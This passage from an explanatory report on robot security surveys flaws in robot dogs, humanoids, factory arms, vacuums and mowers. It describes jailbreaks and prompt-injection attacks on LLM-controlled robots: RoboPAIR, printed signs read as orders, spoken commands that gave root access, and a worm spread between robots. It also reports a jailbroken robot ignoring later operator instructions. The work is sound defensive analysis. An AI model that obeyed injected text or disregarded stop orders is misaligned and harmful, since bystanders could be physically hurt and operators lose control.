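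Under the definitions used here, eight of the ten weaknesses belong to the software layer, one to the model layer and one to the hardware layer. Huang and colleagues instead group the first five under "sensors and control modules", the next four under "core components" and the last under "external expansion interfaces". Despite the first group's name, its five weaknesses all affect wireless set-up or network connections, and none involves a false sensor reading.

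The count also depends on how finely one divides the flaws. The first three share one cause, and giving each robot its own key would remove much of the problem. UniPwn had already exposed the shared key and the predictable greeting, although Huang and colleagues call all ten flaws previously undocumented. Their summary lists the fifth flaw as fallback to an obsolete type of Wi-Fi encryption, but their table and detailed account list it as the factory password.

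The two ownership flaws are more dangerous together. An attacker could remove the owner's account, claim the robot before the owner reconnected, and repeat the process whenever the owner got it back. An attacker could also claim a new robot while its buyer was still setting it up.

Only the sixth weakness concerned the language model. The Go2's chat system refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe role-play. Huang and colleagues argue that a similar jailbreak could affect movement if the chat system controls the robot's actions, but their demonstration covered only speech. They recommend separating conversation from motor control.

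The study reports no response from Unitree, and researchers have since found more flaws in the Go2. NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) records missing authentication in the middleware, which let an attacker on a nearby network run code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a command-injection flaw, the same broad type as UniPwn but found 13 months later. It was published on 24 October 2026 and rated 9.4 out of 10, with no known exploitation.

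### How far an attack could spread

A takeover can reach many robots through a central service, or pass from one robot to the next. The published tests of both are small:

| Flaw | Possible route to more robots | Extent of published testing |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote access | One key for the whole service | The two researchers' own robots |
| UniPwn | Bluetooth, from robot to robot | A reboot, with no spread reported |
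| Firmware encryption | One altered update for many robots | No undetected delivery method known at disclosure |
| G1 EDU over Bluetooth | Bluetooth, from robot to robot | Two robots in one room |

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes another demonstration at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, where attackers hijacked robots by voice command or short-range wireless and spread the attack to nearby units, including some not in active use. The account is second-hand and omits the number of robots involved. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, also presents an untested planning scenario in which an attack spreads through 100 humanoids in a munitions factory.

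A simple model from epidemiology shows what the two-robot test leaves open. Suppose an infected robot comes within range of $n$ vulnerable robots before someone cleans it, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. It infects on average

$$R=np$$

others, and an outbreak can grow only if $R$ is greater than 1. Laflamme's test showed that $p$ was above zero for that firmware, but not how high it was across different robots and rooms. It also gave no information about $n$.

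A robot in a flat may never come near another of the same make, so $R$ would be close to zero however reliable the attack was. In a warehouse where each robot passes 20 others, an attack that worked only one time in ten would still give $R=2$. Repair workshops, trade fairs and rental companies could do more to spread an attack than their size suggests, because they bring together robots that later go to different places.

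These two kinds of spread need different fixes. A maker can close a central service in a day, as Unitree eventually did for the Go1. To stop a Bluetooth worm, the maker has to get new firmware onto enough robots to bring $R$ below 1, even if some owners never update. The G1 EDU attack needed both Bluetooth and the cloud, so one change to the server stopped Laflamme's version from spreading.

### The Vision 60

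Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) describes three flaws, one of them critical. The robot communicated with the operator's tablet over Wi-Fi or a mobile network, without encryption or authentication. An attacker who captured some of this traffic could imitate the tablet and gain full control of the robot.

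An attacker with a few seconds of physical access could also plug a small Wi-Fi transmitter into one of the robot's external ports, which accepted any device. This would give the attacker lasting wireless access to the robot's data, because its ROS 2 middleware required no authentication by default. The third flaw was in the operator's app, which contained login details that could also give full control.

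INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) reported three more flaws in a later version of the app and its communications. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could open its administration page without logging in, watch the cameras, steer the robot and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator was still connected. An attacker on the connection between the tablet and the robot could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

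The last flaw may be the worst for someone standing near the robot, because an operator who sees the robot behaving strangely will probably try to stop it from the tablet, which the attacker has just disconnected. A stop button on the robot might still work, but someone would have to walk up to the out-of-control robot to press it.

INCIBE reported no solution in either advisory and did not mark the flaws as exploited. The advisories describe an attacker controlling one robot at a time and do not mention spread between robots. Although the company and Unitree sell to very different customers, their flaws are closely similar. Both include unprotected commands, credentials in an app and open middleware.

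### Altered settings in factory arms

Factory arms usually work behind fences or beside trained staff, so an attacker is more likely to reach them over the company's network than from the street. In 2017, Quarta and colleagues, from Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, studied an ABB arm. They altered settings in its controller, the computer that drives the arm's motors, and made the operator's handheld panel show false information.

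Some of these settings determine how strongly the controller corrects a joint that has drifted from its intended position. Others hold calibration values, which the controller uses to work out where the joint is. After an intruder changes these settings, the arm still runs the engineer's program but follows a different path. A small deviation could weaken every weld on a production line without moving the arm far enough to trigger a safety stop. ABB released fixes after the researchers reported the flaws.

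After this kind of tampering, a fixed program keeps sending the arm to the same coordinates even if it misses the part, but a VLA that can see the gripper in its camera images may correct the error and try again. This could keep the robot working, but could also hide the altered settings from maintenance staff until the error grew too large to correct.

### Control below the policy

In most of these cases, an attacker could move the robot without misleading any model. Someone with root access to the computer that runs the motion controller can replace the policy's actions with other commands. Training a language planner to refuse dangerous requests doesn't prevent this, because the commands don't pass through the planner.

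An attacker can also make a humanoid walk without working out how to keep it upright. Unitree's phone app sends simple movement requests, and the robot's own software turns them into steps. Huang and colleagues found that other programs on the owner's phone could forge these requests through the app. A robot following forged requests balances and walks as well as it does for its owner.

A safety controller that the main computer cannot reprogram could still limit the harm, but it is harder to design for a walking robot than for an arm. When a factory arm loses power, its brakes can hold the joints. A humanoid that loses power to its motors falls, and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. It may therefore need to sit or kneel before the power goes off, which requires working software on a computer the intruder does not control.

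## Robot vacuums and mowers: one flaw, a whole fleet

Most of the evidence about the security of robot dogs and humanoids comes from researchers who broke into their own machines, but in May 2024 intruders took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in American homes. Researchers have since found that one vacuum or mower could give an attacker access to hundreds or thousands of others.

### The Ecovacs hijackings

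Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard what sounded like snatches of a voice coming from his vacuum. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) recounts that he opened the Ecovacs app and saw a stranger using the live camera and remote control. He changed his password, but PC Gamer reports that the vacuum started up again and a voice shouted racist obscenities through it. That same day, an intruder used a vacuum in Los Angeles to chase a dog while shouting abuse through its speaker. Five days later, a voice shouted racial slurs through one in El Paso until its owners unplugged it. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that it is unknown how many vacuums were hijacked.

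Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities* reports that Ecovacs attributed the break-ins to credential stuffing, in which attackers try usernames and passwords leaked from other websites. A leaked password could explain the login, but viewing the camera also required a four-digit PIN.

At a Hamburg security conference in December 2023, researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had already shown how weak the PIN was. heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers* explains that only the phone app checked the PIN, so an attacker who bypassed that check could watch the video. A leaked password and this flaw would have been enough for the intrusion, though nobody has published proof that the intruders used them. This route also does not explain why the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password, but the intruder's existing session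 may have stayed open.

Giese and Luedtke also found a Bluetooth flaw that could give an attacker control from up to 100 metres away. It probably doesn't explain the hijackings, because someone would have had to be near homes in three states within a week. The pair spoke at the DEF CON conference in August 2024, three months after the hijackings, although Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* suggests that their talk inspired the intruders.

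Ecovacs took about a year to repair the PIN check after the Hamburg talk. ECOVACS's *Security Advisory* (2024), dated 17 December, credits the two researchers and describes a fix in the app and on the server. Some of the other flaws needed new firmware. For one, CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) lists separate firmware versions for 20 models, and for another it lists no fix. In July 2026, JVN (2026), a Japanese vulnerability database, published ten more entries for Ecovacs' professional cleaning robots and their app. The flaws include a debugging server that the company had left switched on, and one of the ten entries has a catalogue number from 2021.

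### From one mower to 267 others

The intruders in the Ecovacs cases seem to have got into one account at a time. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way into a whole fleet through the Neomow, a robot lawnmower made by Hookii.

An attacker on the same network as a Hookii mower could gain root access through a debugging service that required no login. Every mower stored the same password for the server that relays messages between the mowers and Hookii's cloud, and that server still had its default administrator login. Using these credentials, the researchers listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them. They do not report driving anyone else's mower.

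The mower also sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption and stored a detailed 3D map of the owner's property. One outside client had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded 725 megabytes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do not establish whether it was an intruder. Owners could not have shut out an attacker by putting the mower on a separate Wi-Fi network, because the mower also had its own mobile connection, with no documented way to turn that connection off.

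### An AI agent and 38 flaws

The Hookii attack was part of a test of CAI, an AI agent that Alias Robotics developed to find security flaws. The researchers gave the agent the mower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. The agent started with only each product's name. It looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and built working attacks where it could. A human operator guided the work and stepped in when tests reached the makers' servers.

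The study reports 38 flaws: 9 in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The most serious were simple. The exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone nearby, and its commands included motor control. The window cleaner obeyed 16 commands without a login, including some for its motors, and the researchers infer that an attacker could switch off the suction while it was attached to a window.

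The total of 38 is less well supported than these examples. Two entries are shortcomings in data protection, two come from reading code without a working attack, one is inferred from a chip's default settings, and one appeared only once. Dropping these six would leave 32 and would not change the conclusion that all three products lacked basic access checks.

The study is best known for its claim that the agent made the assessments three to five times faster. The agent needed about 7 hours in total, against an estimated 33 for human experts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that these were not controlled measurements. They also state in the abstract that such flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research to find, which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 33 hours. The only separate human team used for comparison took about five hours on the exoskeleton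 and got similar results.

The companies behind the study have a commercial interest in its conclusions. Alias Robotics sells robot security products, including the Robot Immune System, and according to the study, such products need to evolve into AI-based defences. One co-author works for IOActive, whose *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) ends by offering the company's services to organisations that use robots. The missing logins are still real, but these interests are a reason to test the speed-up independently.

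The study also concludes that anyone with current AI tools could now do this work, but its operators were security professionals, so it did not test what a beginner could achieve. A fair test would give the same robots to people of similar skill, some with the agent and some without, and count only the flaws they could reproduce. If the speed-up held, makers would have many more flaws to prioritise.

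The researchers tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports", and the study records no fixes for any of the products. The researchers chose not to request CVE numbers because they think the system does little to get products repaired, so any measure of robot security based on CVE counts will omit all 38 flaws.

### DJI's Romo

A case from early 2026 is better evidence of what an amateur in robot security can do with AI. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated, and found that he could also reach thousands of other people's machines.

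DJI's servers accepted the login token from Azdoufal's vacuum as if he owned the other vacuums too. The exposed data included live video, sound and maps of homes (Tatar, 2026, *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*). Azdoufal counted between 6,700 and 7,000 vacuums in about 24 countries, according to Particle.news' *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. DJI said it had identified the problem in late January and repaired its servers in early February. It later paid a $30,000 bounty.

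Azdoufal was not looking for a security flaw, and he needed only a vacuum he had bought and a general-purpose coding tool. He could already program, however, so the case does not show that someone without technical skill could have done the same.

### Shark's certificates

Shark's vacuums had a similar flaw on a larger scale. A researcher known as tokay0 took apart one vacuum and used a debug connection to extract its certificate, which identifies the machine to Shark's cloud service. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the service to private inboxes, one for each vacuum. The certificate should have given access only to its own vacuum's inbox, but anyone holding it could also send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same region of Amazon's cloud.

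The researcher tested this on a second model of vacuum. CyberInsider reports that the attack gave full control of the vacuum's software and movement. On models with a camera, an attacker could also have watched live video. The vacuums stored maps of the home and the owner's Wi-Fi password, which was not encrypted.

To estimate how many machines were exposed, tokay0 monitored one region for 24 hours and observed 1,517,605 serial numbers. Of those machines, 673,816 (44%) responded in a way that suggested they supported the remote-command feature. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that the researcher only watched the machines communicate with the cloud and did not test them individually. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against Shark's customers.

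The true number of vulnerable vacuums could be higher, because the count covered only one region, or lower, because some vacuums that supported the feature might have had other protections. An older firmware version on another Shark vacuum came with stricter cloud permissions, which suggests that the company introduced the mistake later. An attacker could not have used such a vacuum's certificate against other machines, but the stricter permissions alone would not have protected the vacuum from an attacker who had a certificate with broader permissions.

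The researcher reported the flaw to SharkNinja, the maker, in March 2026 and published it on 13 July. SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July. The company said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability".

### Why scale changes the risk

In each of these three cases, access to one machine exposed many others:

| Case | Starting access | Why other machines were exposed | Extent of the evidence | Repair |
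|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii | The network of one mower | The same password on every mower, and a default login on the server | 267 mowers listed | None reported |
| DJI Romo | The researcher's own vacuum | A server that accepted one vacuum's token for others | About 6,700 to 7,000 vacuums counted | Server changes in early February 2026 |
| Shark | Hands-on access to one vacuum | A certificate with permissions for a whole region | One other vacuum controlled; 673,816 gave a relevant response | Cloud change on 20 July 2026 |

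Giving every robot its own credential would have solved only part of Hookii's problem, and doing so did not protect Shark's customers. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who distinguishes authentication, which establishes which machine is connecting, from authorisation, which determines what that machine may do. Shark's cloud identified the vacuum correctly but allowed it to do too much. Unitree's cloud service had a comparable flaw, since it gave a robot's key to any account holder.

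A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a maker has sold $N=1{,}000$ robots, and each has an independent probability $q=0.001$ that an attacker extracts its credential. If each credential controls only its own robot, the expected number of compromised robots is

$$Nq=1.$$

If any one credential controls the whole fleet, the expected number is

$$N\left(1-(1-q)^N\right)\approx 632.$$

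The individual robots are no easier to break into in the second case, but the attacker needs to succeed only once and can choose the least protected robot. An attacker can also buy a robot and take it apart at home, which may raise the probability of extracting one credential to nearly 1, however careful the other owners are.

Physical access therefore deserves a higher place in a threat model than it would if it always limited an attacker to one robot at a time. The Shark attack started in the hardware layer, with a debug connection, and reached other vacuums through the software layer. Testing the vacuum and the cloud service separately could have found a modest flaw in each and missed the attack chain, so Shuttleworth recommends testing the whole connected product.

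Dividing a fleet also limits the damage. The Shark certificate worked only within one cloud region, so it could not command every Shark vacuum in the world. A maker could use much smaller groups, though separate permissions for each robot would be better still.

A central service also makes repairs faster. SharkNinja and DJI each blocked access to other people's vacuums by changing their own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. Firmware fixes take longer and leave more room for mistakes. In September 2026, CISA told owners of two Eufy vacuums to install version 1.6.4 or later. In October, the agency corrected this to 1.4.6 or later for the Omni C20 and 3.1.36 for the Omni X10 Pro, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). An X10 Pro owner who followed the first notice could have thought the vacuum was safe while it still lacked the fix.

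A cloud repair cannot recover data that an attacker has already copied. If someone had read a Wi-Fi password from a Shark vacuum before 20 July, the password would have kept working until the owner changed it. The repair also might not remove software that an intruder had already installed on a robot. The maker would still need to check the robots themselves, and might have to replace their credentials.

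The cloud service also remains a target. Strict permissions stop an attacker from using one robot's credential to control another, but an intruder who controls the maker's servers may be able to change those permissions or send commands directly.

For a robot run by a learned policy, the effect of a cloud intrusion depends on where the commands enter. The Shark flaw let an attacker run programs on the vacuum's computer. The same access on a humanoid could bypass the policy. The Ecovacs intruders used the ordinary remote control. If a humanoid's app passed instructions to a policy rather than controlling the robot directly, the policy might refuse an order to hit someone. It would have much less reason to refuse an order to walk into the bedroom and look around, because the owner might ask for the same thing.

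## Instructions that mislead a robot's language model

Some robots pass their owner's instructions through a language model, which may refuse a dangerous order even when it comes from a hijacked app. In 2024, researchers measured how often these refusals hold up. The early tests covered only harmful plans and movements, but by the end of 2025 one team had used a single sentence to take over a humanoid robot's computer.

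### RoboPAIR and three kinds of success

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreak method, on three systems. They had full knowledge of Dolphins, an open-source self-driving model from Nvidia, partial knowledge of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner, and only query access to the model in a Unitree Go2 robot dog. They chose seven harmful tasks for each system, such as colliding with a person, and tried each task five times.

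| System | Attacker's knowledge | What counted as success | Direct requests | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | Full | A plan that would be dangerous if a car followed it | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | Partial | Actions that carried out the harmful task | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | Queries only | Physical movement | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The three perfect scores measure different things. Dolphins wrote driving plans from short video clips, but no car moved. The Go2 did move, although some of its harmful tasks were ordinary movements. To "deliver a bomb", for example, it walked forward a metre and sat down. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the harm depends on context, since walking forward is dangerous only if someone is in the way.

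The Go2 attack also relied on more access than "queries only" suggests. The team extracted the hidden instructions Unitree gave the model, searched offline for a working jailbreak, then read it into Unitree's phone app. The attack suits someone with the owner's phone or a hijacked account better than a stranger in the street.

The model in the Go2 could call 24 functions, and one of them switched off obstacle avoidance. When the researchers used it, the robot walked into whatever was in front of it. By contrast, the Jackal's planner could not adjust the sensors or bypass the software that controlled the robot's movements. A list of permitted functions is a useful limit, but the Go2's list included a safety feature that a language model had no good reason to control.

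Robey and colleagues informed the three manufacturers and leading AI companies before publication. Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the manufacturers did not reply to questions from the press. The Go2 apparently used GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, so these rates are a poor guide to robots with current models.

### Signs that a robot reads as orders

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who cannot touch a vehicle or break into its software but can put a printed sign in front of its camera. The attacker knows the instructions the developer gave the vehicle's model and can test signs on the same model beforehand. A passer-by could place such a sign, but designing it takes preparation.

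The team tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on three tasks, using images that had played no part in designing the signs. They then printed signs for a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the decision the attacker wanted:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
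| Drone chooses a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car decides how to proceed | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter because a model can make the attacker's choice by mistake. In the driving task, InternVL did so in a third of cases without a sign, so adding one raised the rate by only 18 percentage points. For the real vehicle, the team counted the model's decisions on photographs from the vehicle's camera, so 92.5% is the rate of wrong decisions, not collisions. In a separate simulation of the whole landing, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the dangerous one in 92% of runs.

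UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, which announced the study's presentation at a 2026 IEEE conference, gave an attack success rate of 68.1% for the drone landing. The later version of the paper gives 72.8% for the images used to design the sign.

GPT-4o noticed the obstacle and wrote in its explanation that the vehicle might crash, but cited the sign as a reason to drive on. It had read the sign correctly but given it too much authority. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby might not understand what a robot has just read.

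A robot that ignored all writing would resist these attacks but could not follow useful signs. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who use signs to direct traffic. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction might work in a household, where the robot can recognise everyone entitled to give it orders, but not on a public street.

An attacker may also just want the robot to fail. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) treats this as a separate goal, pursued by using text in the scene to make the robot abandon its legitimate task. A robot that refuses dangerous orders could still be stopped this way, because an order to stop working is rarely dangerous.

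Newer models can still be misled. In August 2026, a group called BT6 demonstrated attacks on a Go2 running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that the attackers used only the robot's standard camera and microphone, and that both speech and a visual code made it behave more aggressively. Antipov gives no success rates, so it is unclear whether these models are harder to mislead than GPT-4o.

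BT6 also described cases in which the earlier instruction made the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later ones. Such a robot may therefore not stop when an operator tells it to, which is another reason to have a stop button that does not depend on the model.

### Text, speech and false readings on one robot

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) compared several ways of getting false information to a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2. In the text and speech tests, an attack counted as successful if the robot went to the wrong one of two zones.

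| Channel | Access assumed | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, entered as if the robot had read it | Ability to change a label in the robot's surroundings | 100 runs for each of three variants on five models | 0% to 100%; average 83.5% |
| Camera | The same | Text-reading software on five images | All five read correctly; no movement tested |
| Microphone | Ability to speak near the robot | 30 runs per variant on one model | 100%, 100% and 96.7% |
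| False range readings | Ability to publish middleware messages | 30 runs per variant on one model | 100% for all three |

Model size did not reliably predict resistance. The largest Llama model tested, with 70 billion parameters, followed all three variants in every run, and so did Gemma 3n, with about 4 billion. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, always resisted one variant but always followed the other two. Dorzhiev tested only one model of each size, and their training also differed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of size.

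DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the only model with intermediate results, at 99%, 93% and 61%. The third variant had appeared to work every time in a sample of five, and Dorzhiev concludes that perfect scores from small studies are unreliable. This is right for a single task, since five successes in five attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 55%. It applies less to RoboPAIR's total for each robot, because 35 successes in 35 independent attempts would put the average rate at 92% or more. The 61% figure is also somewhat low as a measure of the model's behaviour, because 15 of the 100 runs timed out and counted as failures. Without them, the rate would be 72%.

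For the speech test, Dorzhiev generated one clear synthetic recording for each variant, transcribed it once, and used that transcription in all 30 runs. The percentages therefore measure how the model responded to the words, but not how often a robot in a noisy room would recognise them correctly.

The attack with false range readings required much deeper access. The attacker had to publish messages on the robot's middleware, for example through a malicious program on the robot or a connection to an unsecured network. Dorzhiev calls this lidar spoofing, although the attacker sent false data that appeared to come from the sensor rather than aiming a laser at it. Other software then turned the data into a description of the surroundings for the language model. The robot turned or stopped as it should have if the obstacles had been real, so the 100% rate reflects a lack of checks on the data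 more than a weakness in the model's training.

Dorzhiev concedes that an attacker with this access could command the motors directly. False readings would mainly help an attacker who wanted to avoid notice. The model would issue the movement commands, so a monitor that accepts only commands from the model would let them through, and the logs would show a robot avoiding obstacles. ROS 2's optional security features can block both unauthorised sensor readings and unauthorised motor commands, and turning them on would protect the robot from these attacks more than retraining the model would.

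A filter placed in front of the model stopped all the known text attacks and accepted all 20 ordinary commands that Dorzhiev tried. Of 570 disguised attempts, 58 (10.2%) both passed the filter and misdirected the robot. All 58 came from two of the 19 disguises, which worked 30 and 28 times out of 30, so an attacker who found either one would almost always succeed. Three other disguises also passed the filter, but the model did not carry out the instructions they hid.

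### From a sentence to the whole computer

The attacks so far either caused movements the robot could already make or began with access to its software. At the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025, researchers from the security company DARKNAVY showed that a language model could give an attacker that access. Qu, Xu and Xiao report in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a single spoken or typed sentence to the AI agent in a Unitree humanoid let an attacker run code with root privileges.

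heise's *39C3* identifies the robot as a G1 and says it used ChatGPT's language model to turn spoken requests into actions. As with any language planner, other software carried out what the model wrote. On the G1, that software could run system commands as well as movements, and it ran them as root. Once the researchers had misled the model, its output worked much like a command typed by an administrator.

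The attack chain needed three things: a model that accepted the instruction, software that would run system commands for it, and root privileges for those commands. In an attack tree, these would be the children of an AND node. If the software had accepted only a fixed list of movements, the same instruction could at worst have produced a bad sequence of movements. If it had accepted system commands but run them with few privileges, the attacker would have needed another flaw to gain full control.

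The difference between training a model and limiting its permissions can be written down. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions that the software will carry out, $q(a)$ the probability that an attacker gets the model to request action $a$, and $h(a)$ the harm it would do. An attacker with one attempt, who chooses the action with the greatest expected harm, can achieve

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} q(a)\,h(a).$$

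Better training lowers $q(a)$, while a permission limit removes actions from $\mathcal{A}$. The difference matters most when the attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, 200 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help the attacker if the software cannot perform the action.

The software that carries out the model's requests has to enforce the limits on the model's permissions. An attacker who can override the model's other instructions may also be able to override a written instruction never to run system commands.

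If the agent accepts speech from anyone within earshot, a bystander with no account could have more control than the owner has through the app. With root access, the researchers could view the head camera, according to heise. Unitree said that only its next generation of hardware could fix a separate radio flaw, but the article mentions no fix for the agent.

### What voice and radio each achieved

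Two of the three congress speakers, Qu and Xu, had also carried out the GEEKCon demonstration in Shanghai earlier in 2025. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) describes how they used speech alone to exploit the AI agent in an internet-connected Unitree humanoid and take full control of the robot. That robot then infected a second, offline one over a short-range wireless link. This took less than three minutes. On the researchers' command, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

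The voice attack is probably the one the researchers presented in Hamburg within two months after that report, since the researchers, manufacturer and target were the same. The published accounts do not confirm that both attacks used the same flaw.

The attackers took over the first robot by speaking to it and the second through a wireless flaw, but headlines about the event tended to merge the two steps. One example is OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, though its text does mention wireless links. Fanatical Futurist calls the link NFC, the technology used for contactless payment, which normally works over a few centimetres. This may be a mistranslation, because the congress abstract uses "near-field radios" when describing short-range routes into the robots, and lists Bluetooth but not NFC among them.

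In a third demonstration, reported in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and made it rush at a reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attackers first gained remote control and then commanded the motors without going through the official controller. Qiao does not mention a voice command, so the attack may not have involved the language model.

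| Demonstration | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, AI agent | A spoken or typed sentence | Root access to the robot's computer |
| Congress, handheld remote | A radio flaw | Remote control of another person's robot |
| Congress, cloud service | A server flaw combined with the agent attack | A route to internet-connected robots |
| Congress, punching | Altered firmware on the researchers' robot | Punches at a test dummy |
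| GEEKCon, first robot | Speech | Full control |
| GEEKCon, second robot | Wireless link from the first robot | Control of an offline robot |
| Demonstration for Qiao | Remote takeover; exact route not stated | A humanoid rushing at a reporter |

A spoken codeword set off the punches at the congress, but according to heise, the researchers had already altered the firmware to add the movement. Refusing violent requests would therefore not have prevented the punches, though the codeword makes them easy to mistake for the result of a jailbreak.

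These demonstrations have no reported success rates, so they do not show how reliably a stranger could use the same methods in a crowded room.

### Which defence prevents which outcome

A misled model can lead to three outcomes that need different defences:

| Outcome | Example | Effect of a better-trained model | Effect of a permission limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful movement within the robot's normal abilities | Robey and colleagues' tests on the Go2 | Prevents some cases, if the model can recognise the danger | Prevents only movements the robot does not need |
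| Control of the robot's computer | The congress attack on the AI agent | Makes the attack less likely | Blocks this route |
| Spread to other machines | The second robot at GEEKCon | May protect the first robot, but does not secure the wireless link | The same, unless it also restricts what robots accept from each other |

Harmful movements are the hardest to prevent with permissions because a useful robot must walk, lift and push. A maker can stop the model from switching off obstacle avoidance and can limit speed near people. Beyond that, something has to judge whether a permitted movement is dangerous in the current situation. A better-trained model or a separate program that checks the model's plans could do some of this.

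A household robot's conversation software rarely needs unlimited rights over the operating system, so removing those rights makes the robot little less useful. After testing the Go2, Huang and colleagues recommended separating conversation from motor control, but the congress attack shows that this separation is not enough. A chat program with no direct connection to the motors could still give an attacker root access, which the attacker could then use to reach the motors.

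The invented attack tree from earlier gives a rough idea of what a permission limit is worth. Take the version in which an intruder on the main computer can disable the safety controller. Now suppose that misleading the planner, with probability 0.1, also gives control of that computer, as it did on the G1. Either this attack or a conventional takeover, with probability 0.3, is then enough to cause harm. The remaining route, a misleading scene, still has to get past the safety controller:

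$$P(\text{harm})=1-(0.9\times0.7)+(0.9\times0.7\times0.02\times0.1)\approx0.371.$$

| Change | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.371 |
| Halve the chance of misleading the planner | 0.336 (down 9%) |
| Keep the planner's output away from system commands | 0.308 (down 17%) |
| Use a planner that nobody can mislead | 0.301 (down 19%) |

Limiting the planner's permissions reduces risk almost as much as making the planner impossible to mislead, because an attacker who misleads it can then only make the robot move, and the safety controller stops nine in ten of those movements. Most of the remaining risk comes from conventional takeovers, which neither change affects. If the safety controller were fully independent of the main computer, the planner's access to system commands would not raise the probability of physical harm from a single attempt, but it would still expose the camera and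 microphone.

Whether an attack spreads between robots depends mainly on how they authenticate each other's messages. An attack using Unitree's earlier Bluetooth flaw could, according to its discoverers, have spread between robots without involving a language model. An attack might also spread through speech, from one robot's loudspeaker to another's microphone, and a better-trained model would help in that case. At GEEKCon, however, a wireless attack compromised the second robot even though it was offline.

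## Adversarial objects and false sensor signals

Adversarial objects can mislead a robot without any words. Researchers have used printed patches and a patterned ball to make robot arms fail at simple tasks, but similar attacks on the traffic-sign readers of commercial cars mostly failed. Sensor spoofing affects more systems, because it misleads any software that relies on the reading, whether learned or hand-written.

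### Why a small object can change a movement

A VLA turns the hundreds of thousands of numbers in a camera image into a few numbers, such as how far to move the gripper. Training fits the policy to images like those in its training data and does little to constrain how it responds to other images. Small changes to many pixels can also add up. Suppose 10,000 pixels each shift the gripper's target by a thousandth of a millimetre. If the shifts are in random directions, they mostly cancel and leave about a tenth of a millimetre, but a pattern that makes them all point the same way moves the target by a centimetre.

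Many VLAs also use attention, a calculation that sets how much each region of the image counts towards an action. If region $i$ has a relevance score $s_i$, its weight is

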